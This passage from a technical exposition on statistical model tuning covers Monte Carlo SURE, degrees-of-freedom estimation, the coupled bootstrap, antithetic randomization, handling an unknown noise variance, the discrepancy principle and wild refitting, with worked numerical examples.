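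D estimates the divergence, so SURE is the training error of the first fit plus 2σ²D/n.

To see why, write Jᵢⱼ for the derivative of fitted value i with respect to response j. For small h, the i-th fitted value changes by about h times the sum of Jᵢⱼvⱼ over j, so D is close to the sum of vᵢvⱼJᵢⱼ over all pairs. A pair with i = j contributes vᵢ²Jᵢᵢ, which averages Jᵢᵢ. A pair with i ≠ j averages zero, because vᵢ and vⱼ are independent. The average of D is therefore close to the sum of the Jᵢᵢ, which is the trace of J, or the divergence.

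Suppose there are two observations, with J₁₁ = 0.6, J₂₂ = 0.4 and both cross terms equal to 0.3. D is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.6 if the two signs in the probe agree, and 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.4 if they differ. The two cases are equally likely, so D averages 1.0, the correct value.

### The noise in one probe

When J is symmetric and the probe is normal, the variance of D is twice the sum of the squared entries of J, which is 2p for least squares on p inputs. With 10 inputs, a single probe gives a poor estimate, with mean 10 and standard deviation 4.5. For 200 observations and a noise variance of 1, the resulting correction has mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.045.

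For ridge regression and smoothing splines, the variance is at most twice the degrees of freedom, so the relative standard error of one probe is at most √(2/df). This bound is 45% for 10 degrees of freedom and 1% for 20,000. Ramani and colleagues worked with images of at least 65,000 pixels, where one probe is enough. They also noted that most denoisers act locally, so the products in the sum are nearly independent and their errors average out.

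Random signs give an estimate with lower variance than normal numbers do, because vᵢ² is always 1 and the diagonal terms add no noise. When each fitted value depends only on its own response, as in clipping, one sign probe is essentially exact. For least squares with 10 inputs and 200 observations, the gain from using signs is negligible because almost all the noise comes from the cross terms.

Tuning depends on differences between candidates, and these can be estimated with less variance by using the same probe for all of them. In the earlier ridge example with 50 observations, the penalties λ = 1 and λ = 4 differ by 0.73 degrees of freedom. The estimated difference has a standard deviation of 3.1 with a separate normal probe for each penalty and 0.62 with a shared probe. Even 0.62 is too much in that example, since it changes the corrected error by 0.049 when the two candidates are only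 0.021 apart. With 50 observations, one may as well perturb the responses one at a time and get the exact answer.

### Step size and random seeds

For a linear smoother the step size makes no difference, apart from rounding. For other methods it can be too small or too large.

If h is too small, numerical error outweighs the change in the fit. For 200 responses of size around 1, with an independent error of δ in each fitted value, the error in D is about 20·δ/h. With single-precision rounding, where δ is near 0.00000006, D is accurate to about 0.1 degrees of freedom for any h above 0.00001. An iterative solver that stops within 0.0001 of its answer needs h above 0.02 for the same accuracy, so the solver's tolerance usually sets the lower limit on h.

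If h is too large, the slope of the fit changes over the step, which biases D. Ramani and colleagues tried a range of steps on two nonlinear denoisers and found that the SURE curves nearly coincided over several orders of magnitude, drifting away from the true error only at the largest steps. They also tested an older Monte Carlo form of generalized cross-validation, with its recommended larger step, on a wavelet method. The setting it selected was far from the best in every case, and using a small step instead greatly improved the results.

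Random seeds can cause larger errors than either. Most training programs draw random starting weights and process the data in small groups, called batches, in a random order. If the second fit uses a different seed, the change in the fitted values includes the difference between two random runs. For example, if a network's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, then with 200 observations and h = 0.01, the seed noise alone gives D a standard deviation of about 100 degrees of freedom. Both fits therefore need the same starting weights, batch order and any other random draws, such as the resamples in a random forest. Steps that use the responses need to be rerun on the perturbed data. If an inner cross-validation chooses the penalty, for instance, it has to be repeated, or the estimate will omit the degrees of freedom that come from choosing the penalty.

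Repeating the calculation with h ten times larger and ten times smaller is a useful check. Scatter that grows as h shrinks suggests rounding error, a loose solver tolerance, mismatched seeds or a method whose fit jumps as the data change, while a steady drift in the estimate as h grows suggests curvature. Another check is to run the same code on a least-squares fit, where the estimates should average p.

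### Larger perturbations and jumps

The idea of perturbing the data and refitting is older than Monte Carlo SURE. In 1998 Jianming Ye defined the *generalized degrees of freedom* of any modelling procedure as the sum, over all observations, of the sensitivity of each fitted value to its own response. To estimate them, one adds fresh random noise to all the responses many times and refits each time. For each observation, one regresses the fitted value on the noise added to its response across the refits, and the sum of the slopes estimates the degrees of freedom. Leo Breiman had proposed nearly the same method in 1992. According to Oliveira and colleagues, Ramani's group seems to have unknowingly rediscovered Breiman's method.

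The approaches differ mainly in the size of the perturbation. Breiman and Ye warned against small perturbations and favoured added noise with more than half the variance of the real noise. Ramani and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to SURE as the perturbation shrinks, so they made it as small as numerical precision allowed. Each choice suited the methods it was meant for. Ye wanted to count the degrees of freedom used by variable selection, where a small change in the data can make the fit jump, while most of the denoisers in the 2008 paper don't have such jumps.

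The cutting rule from earlier, which sets small responses to zero, shows the problem. For 100 responses of pure noise with variance 1, its true degrees of freedom are 80 and its divergence averages 32. Monte Carlo SURE with sign probes and h = 0.01 returns about 32 in 62% of runs, because no response crosses a threshold. In the other runs at least one response crosses, and each crossing adds 1/h = 100, so the estimate is about 132 or more. The estimates average 80, as they should, but no single run comes near that value. With h = 0.001, 95% of runs return about 32 and the rest return more than 1,000. Ramani and colleagues saw the same instability when they applied a hard-thresholding denoiser to an image, where the SURE curves became more erratic as the step shrank.

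Perturbations as large as the noise make crossings common and the estimate stable, but they change the quantity being estimated. For the cutting rule, normal perturbations with the full noise variance give 92 degrees of freedom on average instead of 80, and 92 is the correct number for data with twice the noise variance.

Ye's measure is useful when there is no other way to calculate a method's degrees of freedom. Hauenstein, Wood and Dormann (2017), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using generalized degrees of freedom*, applied it to random forests and boosted regression trees and compared it with cross-validation. Elder (2020), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, found that in a problem with two inputs, an average of several decision trees, each fitted to a resampled copy of the data, had fewer generalized degrees of freedom than one of its component trees. The ensemble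 has many more parameters, but averaging smooths the jumps in the trees' predictions, so the ensemble's predictions follow the responses less closely.

The usual way to turn Ye's degrees of freedom into an error estimate is to add the penalty to the training error of the original fit. Because the training error comes from the original data and the penalty from noisier data, the sum need not estimate the error for either. Oliveira and colleagues ran simulations with 100 observations, 200 inputs and perturbation variances from 0.05σ² to σ². The estimate was unbiased for ridge. At the larger perturbations, it was much too high for the lasso with a fixed tuning parameter and too low for a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

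### The coupled bootstrap

Oliveira and colleagues proposed a method that estimates the error directly and skips the degrees of freedom. It makes two noisy copies of the responses, fits the method to one and scores it on the other. Draw a vector w of normal noise with variance σ², choose a small positive number α, and form

training copy: y + √α · w

test copy: y − w/√α

The same w goes into both copies with opposite signs. The factors √α and 1/√α cancel, so the covariance between the copies is the variance of y minus the variance of w. Both variances are σ², so the covariance is zero, and for normal data that makes the copies independent. (If the noise variance is wrong, the copies are correlated and the test copy no longer gives a fair test.) Both copies have the true means μᵢ. One then fits the method to the training copy, takes the average squared error on the test copy, and subtracts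 the average of wᵢ²/α to remove the noise added to the test copy. Averaging the result over B draws of w gives the estimate.

The estimator's expected value is the in-sample error the method would have if the training responses had noise variance (1 + α)σ² instead of σ². For a correctly specified least-squares fit with 10 inputs, 200 observations and σ² = 1, the true in-sample error is 1.05, and the estimator's expected value with α = 0.05 is 1.0525. Oliveira and colleagues prove a general bound on this bias, but it is very loose in cases like this one.

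The fitted values can jump as the data change, because the proof relies only on the independence of the two copies and doesn't use derivatives. In the simulations, the coupled bootstrap estimated its target accurately for forward stepwise selection, the lasso tuned by cross-validation, and the smooth methods. It can treat a whole pipeline, including the tuning step, as one method.

Smaller values of α make the error estimate more variable. At α = 0.05, the test copy has variance 21σ². In the least-squares example, the added noise gives an estimate from one draw a standard deviation of about 0.62, for a quantity close to 1, and averaging 100 draws reduces this to 0.062. The variance from the added noise is proportional to 1/(Bα) for B draws, so halving α requires twice as many refits to keep it the same. Using the same draws for all candidates helps again, because the noise in a comparison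 depends on how far apart the two fits are. α can therefore be much larger for ranking candidates than for estimating their error. In a denoising example, even α = 0.5 led to nearly the same penalty as SURE.

For methods that satisfy the conditions of Stein's lemma, the coupled bootstrap estimate approaches SURE as the number of draws goes to infinity and then α goes to zero. For methods with jumps, the estimate on a given data set still approaches the SURE formula, but the formula is wrong for these methods. The coupled bootstrap is right on average at every positive α, but as α shrinks, more of that average comes from rare data sets with a response very close to a jump, as with the cutting rule.

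*Cross-Validation with Antithetic Gaussian Randomization* (Liu, Panigrahi and Soloff, 2024) removes most of the coupled bootstrap's variance by drawing the K noise vectors so that they always sum to zero. With K = 2 they are w and −w. Most of the noise in the coupled bootstrap comes from w/√α multiplied by the responses and the original fit, which are the same in every draw. These products cancel when the vectors sum to zero, leaving terms that depend on the change in the fit. Monte Carlo SURE avoids the same noise by subtracting the original fitted values. With antithetic noise, the variance for a smooth method stays bounded as α goes to zero. In the least-squares example, two refits give a standard deviation of 0.045, lower than the coupled bootstrap's with 100 refits.

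Liu and colleagues compared their estimator with leave-one-out cross-validation on 100 observations, using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. With K = 2 and α = 0.01, their estimator had a lower mean squared error over 1,000 simulations and needed a fiftieth as many fits. They also show that its average over the added noise equals SURE for a smoothed version of the method, which averages the original predictions over many noisy copies of the data. This averaging turns jumps in the predictions into steep slopes, so the estimator remains usable for methods with jumps.

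But it is less accurate there. Chattopadhyay, Liu and Panigrahi (2026), in *On the optimality of antithetic randomization for cross-validation*, prove that for methods with a finite number of jumps the variance grows at most like 1/√α, compared with 1/α for any scheme whose vectors do not sum to zero. Cutting α by a factor of 100 multiplies the variance by at most about 10. If the locations of the jumps are known, as for a ridge regression that sets small coefficients to zero, adding a term with mean zero makes the variance bounded again. For smooth methods, they show that a zero sum is both necessary and sufficient for bounded variance.

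### Differentiating through the fit

When the fitting program is made of differentiable operations, automatic differentiation can compute the product of the probe and J directly. This replaces the second fit and removes the step size, but the estimate still has noise from the random probe.

Nobel and colleagues built this for methods with a convex penalty. Existing general software for differentiating the solution of a convex problem was slow, taking 1,929 seconds on a lasso with 500 observations and 1,000 inputs. Their own program *unrolls* the solver, which means applying the chain rule backwards through its iterations. Their program took 2.9 seconds on the same lasso, and 114 seconds on a matrix-completion problem (filling in the missing entries of a matrix) with two million parameters.

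Unrolling also solves a problem that arises when a solver is stopped early. A few coefficients may still be nonzero that would have reached zero with more iterations, so counting nonzero coefficients can mislead. Deledalle, Vaiter and colleagues (2014), in *Stein Unbiased GrAdient estimator of the Risk (SUGAR) for multiple parameter selection*, recommend estimating the degrees of freedom of the iterate actually computed, which makes the number of iterations part of the method.

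Nobel and colleagues reduce the probe noise with the Hutch++ estimator. The noise of a random probe comes largely from the few directions in which the fit responds most strongly. Hutch++ uses a third of its matrix-vector products to find those directions, a third to compute their share of the trace exactly, and the last third to probe the remainder at random. They used 102 products in total, and computed the trace exactly for problems with up to 102 observations.

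The remaining noise from the probes hardly mattered. On matrix completion with 200,000 observed entries, they recomputed the estimate 100 times on each of 20 data sets, and the spread due to the probes was much smaller than the spread of SURE. SURE stayed within 2.5% of the true risk over 2,000 data sets. In a sweep over penalty strengths, the error was below 0.9% for each of six data sets. SURE was less accurate on smaller problems. For the lasso with 500 observations, it was 0.40 per observation when the true risk was 0.50, and a better estimate of the trace could not have closed that gap because the formula used was already exact.

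### Several hyperparameters at once

Ramani and colleagues estimate that a bracketing search over one hyperparameter finds the minimum of SURE in about ten evaluations. A grid with ten values for each of three hyperparameters has 1,000 points. In *Automated data-driven selection of the hyperparameters for Total-Variation based texture segmentation*, Pascal, Vaiter and colleagues (2020) call grid search very challenging, if feasible at all, with three or more hyperparameters. A natural alternative is to follow the gradient of SURE with respect to the hyperparameters.

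For many methods, the exact gradient of SURE is useless for tuning. Take the lasso with orthogonal inputs. As λ rises, the training error rises smoothly, while the degrees-of-freedom penalty stays constant except for a drop of 2σ²/n each time a coefficient reaches zero. The derivative of SURE misses these drops, so it is positive at almost every λ where any coefficient is nonzero. Gradient descent would therefore lower λ to zero.

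Deledalle and colleagues escape this by keeping the step size h finite. In the Monte Carlo formula, a coefficient leaves the original fit at one value of λ and the perturbed fit at a slightly different value. Between the two, D changes gradually, and the drop turns into a slope that the gradient registers. The gradient with respect to a hyperparameter θ is

(2/n) · Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ) · ∂ŷᵢ/∂θ + (2σ²/(n·h)) · Σᵢ vᵢ · [∂ŷᵢ(y + h·v)/∂θ − ∂ŷᵢ(y)/∂θ]

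Unrolling the solver gives the derivatives with respect to θ, which a standard quasi-Newton optimiser then uses to tune θ. Deledalle and colleagues prove that the estimated gradient is unbiased in the limit of many observations. An extremely small h is harmful here because it brings back the sudden drops.

Pascal and colleagues extended the method to correlated noise with a known covariance matrix. Lucas, Pascal and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter selection for Discrete Mumford-Shah*, tuned two hyperparameters of a method that smooths an image and finds its contours in one step. That method's objective is not convex, so they averaged the estimates over several probes to make them more robust. This worked about as well as an exhaustive grid search and took much less computation.

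### Cost compared with cross-validation

The table lists the number of fits for each candidate. Each fit in five-fold cross-validation uses 80% of the data, so if fitting time is proportional to the amount of data, the five fits take as long as four full ones.

| Method | Fits per candidate | Works for methods with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 1 | Only where the formula includes them |
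| Monte Carlo SURE, one probe | 2 | No |
| Noise vectors w and −w | 2 | Yes, with more variance |
| Coupled bootstrap, 100 draws | 100 | Yes |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 smaller ones | Yes |

For ten candidates, Monte Carlo SURE takes 20 fits and five-fold cross-validation takes 50. Cross-validation and the two methods that never fit the original responses also need a final fit of the winning candidate on all the data, which Monte Carlo SURE already has.

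The saving disappears quickly as probes are added. Four probes require five fits, and in the example with 10 degrees of freedom they only reduce the standard deviation from 4.5 to 2.2. Perturbation therefore saves computation most clearly when there are many observations and the fit is fairly flexible, because one probe is then enough. Differentiation takes even fewer fits, but an unrolled solver has to store its intermediate results, so memory can become the limit before time does.

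## When the noise variance is unknown

Perturbing the data gives an estimate of the degrees of freedom for almost any method, but SURE and the coupled bootstrap still require the noise variance σ². Outside simulations, σ² is usually unknown and must be estimated.

### What a wrong variance does

Take 100 observations whose squares add up to 300, with a true noise variance of 1. The fitting method shrinks every observation toward zero by the same factor:

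ŷᵢ = yᵢ / (1 + s)

The hyperparameter is s. Each fitted value has slope 1/(1 + s) in its own response, so the method has 100/(1 + s) degrees of freedom. Each residual is the response times s/(1 + s), so the training error is 3·s²/(1 + s)², and

SURE = 3·s²/(1 + s)² + 2σ²/(1 + s)

Write a for the factor 1/(1 + s). SURE becomes 3(1 − a)² + 2σ²a, which is lowest where 1 − a = σ²/3. For n observations whose squares add up to L, the same steps give

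s = nσ² / (L − nσ²)

With σ² = 1 this is 100/(300 − 100) = 0.5. The table shows the effect of assuming a variance of 0.5 or 2 instead. The last column gives each choice's score under the true variance.

| Assumed variance | Chosen s | SURE with the assumed variance | SURE with the true variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.917 | 1.750 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.667 | 1.667 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.667 | 2.000 |

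No shrinkage (s = 0) also scores 2.000, so doubling the assumed variance cancels the entire gain from shrinkage. With an assumed variance of 3 or more, the formula counts all of the squared length as noise, and the estimated risk is lowest when every fitted value is set to zero.

The loss grows with the square of the mistake in the assumed variance. In this example, a mistake of δ raises the score computed with the true variance by δ²/3, so a 10% mistake adds only about 0.003. A rough estimate of σ² is therefore good enough for choosing s. The SURE value itself is more sensitive. Assuming a variance of 0.5 gives an estimated error of 0.917, which is below the noise variance of 1 and so below what any method can achieve.

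Replacing σ² with an estimate shifts each candidate's score by 2·(estimate − σ²)·df/n. This can change the order of candidates whose degrees of freedom differ a lot, but not of candidates with equal degrees of freedom. In the earlier ridge example, where the true variance is 2, any assumed variance between about 0.45 and 2.7 gives the same choice, λ = 1, from the four candidates.

### Residuals of a flexible model

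The usual estimate of σ² comes from the residuals of a model flexible enough to have little bias. For least squares with p inputs,

estimated σ² = RSS / (n − p)

The divisor is n − p because, as with Mallows's Cp, the expected RSS is (n − p)σ² when the p inputs are enough to describe the true means. In the ridge example, least squares on all four inputs gave an RSS of 92 on 50 observations, so the variance estimate is 92/46 = 2.

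If the model misses part of the true function, the missing part stays in the residuals. If the squares of that part sum to B, the variance estimate has expected value σ² + B/(n − p). This bias is always upward and favours candidates that are too stiff, which is why σ² is estimated from a flexible model.

A more flexible model also makes the variance estimate noisier. With normal noise, the estimate has a relative standard error of √(2/(n − p)). For 200 observations, that is 10% with 10 inputs, 14% with 100 and 45% with 190. At p = n the residuals are all zero and the formula gives 0/0, so it can't be used for networks that fit their training data exactly. The method works when p is well below n and the p inputs still capture nearly all of the signal, which is easier to achieve for a smooth curve in one dimension than for a problem with 500 inputs and 300 observations.

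All candidates should use the same estimate of σ². If each used its own, the score for least squares would be the training error times (n + p)/(n − p), and the variance would cancel, as it does in generalized cross-validation. For the reference model that provides the shared estimate σ̂², Mallows's Cp is always RSS/σ̂² − n + 2p = (n − p) − n + 2p = p, so it can't be used to detect that this model lacks an important input.

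### Measuring the noise directly

Two measurements at the same inputs have the same true mean, so their difference is pure noise with variance 2σ². Half the average squared difference over such pairs estimates σ² without any model. With normal noise and m pairs, the relative standard error is √(2/m), or 20% for 50 pairs and 10% for 200.

The repeats have to repeat every source of noise in the data. Suppose a laboratory reads each blood sample twice, and the responses in the data set come from patients whose levels vary from day to day. The two readings capture the error of the machine but miss the daily variation, and σ² comes out too low. Calibration has the same weakness. An instrument pointed at a fixed reference 1,000 times gives the variance of its readings to within about 4.5%, but only the instrument's share of it, and only at the reference's signal level. (Cameras, whose noise rises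 with brightness, are a common case of the latter.)

For data in a natural order, such as a time series, neighbouring observations can act as approximate repeats. Half the average squared difference between neighbours then estimates σ². It overstates σ² by half the average squared change in the true mean, which is small when the curve is smooth and the points are close together. The estimate only works if the noise in neighbouring observations is independent.

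### Noise that is larger for some observations

If observation i has its own noise variance σᵢ², the optimism is still (2/n) times the sum of the covariances between responses and fitted values. For a linear smoother with independent noise, each covariance is σᵢ²Sᵢᵢ, and the correction becomes

(2/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ²·Sᵢᵢ

For a nonlinear method with normal noise, the derivative of each fitted value with respect to its own observation replaces Sᵢᵢ. df alone no longer determines the correction, which also depends on which observations the fit follows closely.

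When a least-squares fit on 10 inputs uses 100 observations, half with noise variance 1 and half with variance 9, the correction depends on how the diagonal entries of S are divided between the halves. If they add up to 8 over the noisier half and 2 over the other half, the correction is (2/100)·(9·8 + 1·2) = 1.48. If the two sums are swapped, it is 0.52. Using the average variance of 5 gives 1.00 in both cases. For a k-nearest-neighbours average, every Sᵢᵢ is 1/k, so using the average variance gives the exact correction.

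If the variance depends on something known, such as which instrument took the measurement, it can be estimated separately for each group. Otherwise, for least squares, the squared residual divided by 1 − Sᵢᵢ is a crude estimate of σᵢ². Each of these estimates is very unreliable on its own, but the correction needs only their weighted sum, in which the errors partly average out.

### Stopping when the residual reaches the noise level

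The *discrepancy principle*, which Phillips and Morozov developed in the 1960s for inverse problems, can choose the number of training steps using only σ² and the training error. It stops training once the training error falls to σ². If the fit equalled the true function, the residuals would be the noise, whose average square is about σ². A lower training error means the model has started to fit the noise.

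This argument ignores that even the best model fits some of the noise. In the shrinkage example, a training error of 1 requires s = 1.37, which gives a SURE of 1.845 with the true variance. The s that minimizes SURE gives 1.667, and its training error is only 0.333 because it uses 67 degrees of freedom for 100 observations. The rule comes much closer to the best choice when the degrees of freedom are a small share of n.

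Sampling noise causes a further problem. Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, point out that even a perfect fit has a training error that differs from σ² by an amount of order σ²/√n. For 10,000 observations with normal noise, the standard deviation of this difference is 0.014σ². If the best fit uses 50 degrees of freedom, the noise it absorbs adds only 0.005σ² to its error, so the standard deviation is nearly three times as large. Most of this noise cancels when SURE compares candidates with each other, but none of it cancels when the discrepancy principle compares the training error with a fixed number. Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß proved in 2017, for one simple kind of estimator, that stopping on the raw residual cannot bring the excess error down faster than 1/√n.

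The remedy is to smooth the residuals before measuring them. Nguyen and Mücke work with kernel methods trained by gradient descent and similar procedures, where T training steps multiply the responses by a matrix S(T). Write e for the list of residuals at the current step t. A smoothed rule of Celisse and Wahl from 2021 stops when

eᵀS(T)e / n ≤ σ²·df(T) / n

The trace of S(T), written df(T), is the degrees of freedom of a fit with T steps. If e were pure noise, the expected value of the left side would equal the right side. S(T) gives little weight to directions that T steps would barely fit, and most of the noise lies in those directions. In the example with 10,000 observations, smoothing with 50 degrees of freedom reduces the standard deviation from 0.014σ² to 0.001σ² or less.

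This rule has its own hyperparameter T, and a bad value makes training stop too early. If T is too small, the test measures only the strongest directions, which the method fits first. If T is too large, the test approaches the raw residual, and noise hides the remaining signal. Nguyen and Mücke require the condition to hold at once for all values of T that start at t and increase by factors of 2.718, up to about n. They prove that the resulting stopping time achieves the best possible rate of convergence even when the smoothness of the true function is unknown.

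They apply the rule to random features, which replace a kernel with M randomly drawn functions and so avoid working with the full n × n kernel matrix. The algorithm tries increasing values of M and stops at the first one that is large enough relative to the degrees of freedom. In their simulations, the algorithm typically stopped near M = d√n for d input dimensions, or about 95 features for 1,000 points in three dimensions, and adding more features hardly lowered the test error. The 2021 rule tended to stop too early and varied more between repetitions, both on that simulated problem and on a data set of concrete strengths with eight inputs.

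Nguyen and Mücke also prove a version for neural networks, in which the same procedure picks the network's width. It covers two-layer networks with smooth activation functions in the *kernel regime*, where the network is so wide that its weights barely move and training behaves like kernel regression. Their experiments use only kernel models. The theorem also requires the width to be at least an unspecified constant times the eighth power of log n, where n is the number of observations. For 1,000 observations, the eighth power is about 5 million, while the algorithm's list of widths ends at 1,000. Unless the constant is tiny, the theorem doesn't apply to any width the algorithm could pick for a data set of that size.

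The approach assumes σ² is known. Nguyen and Mücke cite a result that an estimate can replace σ² without weakening the guarantees, but in small samples, error in the estimate directly affects the stopping threshold. In the shrinkage example, assuming a variance of 2 makes the raw rule choose a fit that scores 2.367, which is worse than no shrinkage.

### Wild refitting

Wainwright (2025), in *Wild refitting for black box prediction*, avoids σ² by letting the residuals supply the noise. The starting point is an identity that holds on any single data set, for any noise. Write wᵢ for the actual noise in response i. The average squared distance between the fitted values and the true means equals

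training error − (1/n)·Σᵢ wᵢ² + (2/n)·Σᵢ wᵢ·(ŷᵢ − μᵢ)

The middle term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The last term is twice the *alignment*, the average product of the noise and the error of the fit. (Wainwright calls the alignment the optimism, but its average, σ²·df/n, is half the optimism as defined earlier.) The noise wᵢ is unknown, so the procedure generates known noise and measures how closely a second fit aligns with it.

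1. Fit the method to the responses and compute the residuals eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ. The residuals may also come from a different, better-centred fit.
2. Multiply each residual by an independent random sign, +1 or −1, and by a scale ρ.
3. Add the results to the fitted values. This gives artificial responses whose true means are the original fitted values.
4. Refit the method to the artificial responses.
5. Average, over the observations, the signed residual (without ρ) times the change in the fitted value from the first fit to the second.

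The result estimates the alignment, and training error plus twice this estimate is a score for tuning.

For a linear smoother we can work out what the procedure estimates. Averaged over the random signs, step 5 gives

(ρ/n) · Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ·eᵢ²

This is half the correction for unequal variances, with ρ·eᵢ² in place of σᵢ². Wild refitting therefore adjusts automatically to noise that is larger for some observations. The residuals are smaller than the noise because the first fit absorbed part of it. For least squares with 10 inputs, 200 observations and equal variances, the squared residuals average 0.95σ², so ρ should be about 1/0.95 = 1.05. With 100 inputs, ρ should be 2. Because ρ multiplies every penalty, an unsuitable value distorts the comparison between candidates just as a wrong variance does. But ρ has a natural starting value near 1 when the degrees of freedom are well below n, while σ² could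 be any positive number.

The estimate from one draw of signs is also noisy. In the 10-input case, the alignment averages 0.05σ² and the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.022σ², the same relative error as for a single random probe.

#### What the upper bound guarantees

Wainwright proves a bound that holds with high probability for the data set at hand, whereas SURE is right only on average over data sets. Let r be at least the distance between the first fit and the fit that the method would produce from noiseless responses, where distances are root-mean-square differences over the training inputs. If ρ puts the refit at a distance of 2r from the first fit, then with probability at least 1 − 4·exp(−t²), the true alignment is at most the estimated alignment plus two remainder terms.

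One remainder depends on how well the fit that supplied the residuals approximates the true function. The other, if the method can represent the true function, is

3r · 2t · (largest noise value) / √n

This can be large. For 10,000 observations with normal noise of variance 1, the largest noise value is about 4. With r = 0.1 and t = 2, the term is 0.048, while the squared distance we want to bound is at most 0.01. The guarantee is informative only for larger samples, and in practice Wainwright uses the estimated alignment without the remainders.

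The proof requires r, which is unknown. A second theorem bounds r by varying ρ. As ρ grows, the distance between the two fits rises and a measure of alignment per unit of distance falls. The bound is tightest where the two curves cross. Finding the crossing takes several refits, because the single refit in the procedure covers only one value of ρ.

A refit is enough, even without knowledge of the method's inner workings, because it solves a worst-case problem. When a method that minimises squared error is given artificial responses, it finds the allowed fit that aligns best with the artificial noise among all those equally close to the original fit. Classical theory has to bound this maximum alignment by analysing the whole class of functions.

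#### Choosing between two kinds of smoothing

Wainwright's first illustration compares two penalties for fitting a curve. Tikhonov smoothing penalises the squared differences between neighbouring fitted values, which suits smooth functions. Total-variation smoothing penalises the absolute differences, which allows a few sharp jumps and suits functions with steps. The true function was a curve with three flat pieces, blurred by increasing amounts. As the blur increased, the true error of Tikhonov smoothing fell and that of total variation rose. The wild estimates, with ρ at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, followed both trends, so the method with the lower estimate could be chosen at each level of blur without σ² or held-out data. The same comparison with SURE would need a value for the variance, and a wrong value would bias the choice towards the method with more degrees of freedom if it was too low, or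 fewer if it was too high.

In another test he used wild refitting with ρ = 1.2 to choose how strongly to constrain a reconstruction of human movement from camera images, with 41 markers over 238 frames. Of nine settings from 200 to 900, the method selected about 330. At 900 the reconstructed figure spun wildly, and at 200 it shrank.

The right ρ depended on the noise. In image denoising with a neural network inside the penalty, ρ = 1.15 was enough for normal noise, and the chosen smoothing matched the best possible. Heavy-tailed noise needed 1.30, and with ρ = 1.0 the estimated squared distance to the true image was negative for some settings. When a central band of the image had much more noise than the rest, 1.30 was again the best of three values, but the chosen smoothing did not match the best possible. Wainwright could rank these values of ρ because he knew the true images.

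#### Conditions on the fitting method

The result assumes that the noise values are independent and symmetric around zero, but they may have different variances and heavy tails. It still holds for skewed noise, with larger constants.

The conditions on the method are stricter. Wainwright's proof covers methods that minimise squared error subject to a hard constraint on the fitted values, and he leaves penalties like those in the smoothing example to future work. To bound r, he also requires the method to be *firmly non-expansive* around the true function. This means that if perturbing the true means by u changes the fit by v, the average of vᵢ² is at most the average of uᵢvᵢ, so the fit never moves further than the perturbation. Least squares over a convex set always satisfies this condition, but the rule that sets small responses to zero does not. With a cutoff at 1, raising a response from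 0.95 to 1.05 moves the fitted value from 0 to 1.05, and 1.05² is far more than 0.10 · 1.05.

Trained networks are generally not guaranteed to be non-expansive. The functions that a network of fixed width can represent do not form a convex set, since the average of two networks with 32 hidden units usually needs 64. Gradient descent also stops short of the exact minimum, and a small change in the responses can lead it to a different solution. Wainwright notes that some non-convex sets satisfy the condition locally, but he does not show this for networks. Networks in the kernel regime are non-expansive, because training multiplies the responses by a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and any such matrix satisfies the inequality. However, they still do not solve the constrained problem in the proof.

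### Other losses and new inputs

Squared error is the wrong measure for many problems, such as predicting probabilities. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Perturbing the Derivative*, extended wild refitting to *Bregman losses*. For a convex function φ, the Bregman loss between a and b is φ(a) − φ(b) − φ′(b)(a − b), and φ(u) = u² gives squared error. Hu and Simchi-Levi add the signed residual, scaled by ρ, to φ′ of the fitted value, then convert the result back into a response. For positive quantities such as counts, with φ(u) = u·log u, this multiplies the fitted value by exp(±ρe), so no artificial response can be negative. For example, a fitted value of 4 with a residual of 2 and ρ = 0.1 becomes 4.89 or 3.27.

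Their bound still needs symmetric noise and a version of the non-expansiveness condition. It is also loose even with a large sample, because it bounds the excess error (the in-sample error beyond that of the true function) by the whole training error plus the estimated alignment and remainders. With a noise variance of 1 and a good fit, the training error is close to 1, so the bound is at least about 1 even when the excess error is 0.05.

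A second 2025 paper by the same two researchers, also titled *Perturbing the Derivative*, allows skewed noise and a wider range of convex losses. It uses two refits, one with the signed perturbations and one with their opposites, because skewed noise can push the fit further in one direction than in the other. This version no longer assumes non-expansiveness if the true function is among those the method can produce. It does assume that those functions form a convex set, so it still excludes ordinary networks. Its bound subtracts the true function's training error, which fixes the earlier paper's problem, but multiplies everything by the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the loss. For the logistic loss with predicted probabilities clipped to the range 0.01 to 0.99, that ratio is about 25. Neither paper reports experiments, and both concern in-sample error only.

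In March 2026 the same pair, Hu and Simchi-Levi, addressed the computation needed for refitting and the restriction to the training inputs in *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting*. They fit the full model once and then run many rounds on small random subsets of the data. In each round they make two artificial copies of the subset with opposite perturbations, refit the model to each, and record the alignments. The average over the rounds replaces the full-size refit. With 8,000 observations, subsets of 219 and 10 rounds, the 20 refits process about 4,400 observations, or 55% of one full fit. With 4,000 observations and 30 rounds, the refits process more than twice as many observations as the full fit, so the reduction in computation depends on a large n and few rounds.

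To extend the bound from the training inputs to new ones, Hu and Simchi-Levi assume that the inputs fill a unit cube with a density bounded above and below, and that the rapidly oscillating parts of every function the method can produce are limited in size. The excess error on new inputs is then at most the in-sample bound multiplied by 4 times the ratio of the highest to the lowest density, plus a term that vanishes as n grows. Even for uniform inputs, the multiplier is 4. Images and text embeddings occupy only a thin part of the space around them, so the lowest density is essentially zero and the bound is infinite. Hu and Simchi-Levi acknowledge the dependence on the density ratio and on the input dimension as weaknesses. The random choice of subsets adds another term to the bound. With 30 rounds and 95% confidence, this term is about 17r times the largest possible noise value, before the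 factor of 4, which is far larger than any realistic excess error.

The experiments test the estimated alignment alone, without the remainders. They cover a small network on a sine curve, a random forest on a step function, a five-layer Transformer on a complicated function of five inputs, and a seven-layer network with heavy-tailed noise, with 500 to 20,000 observations. In all four, the estimate followed the true excess error closely when ρ had a suitable value.

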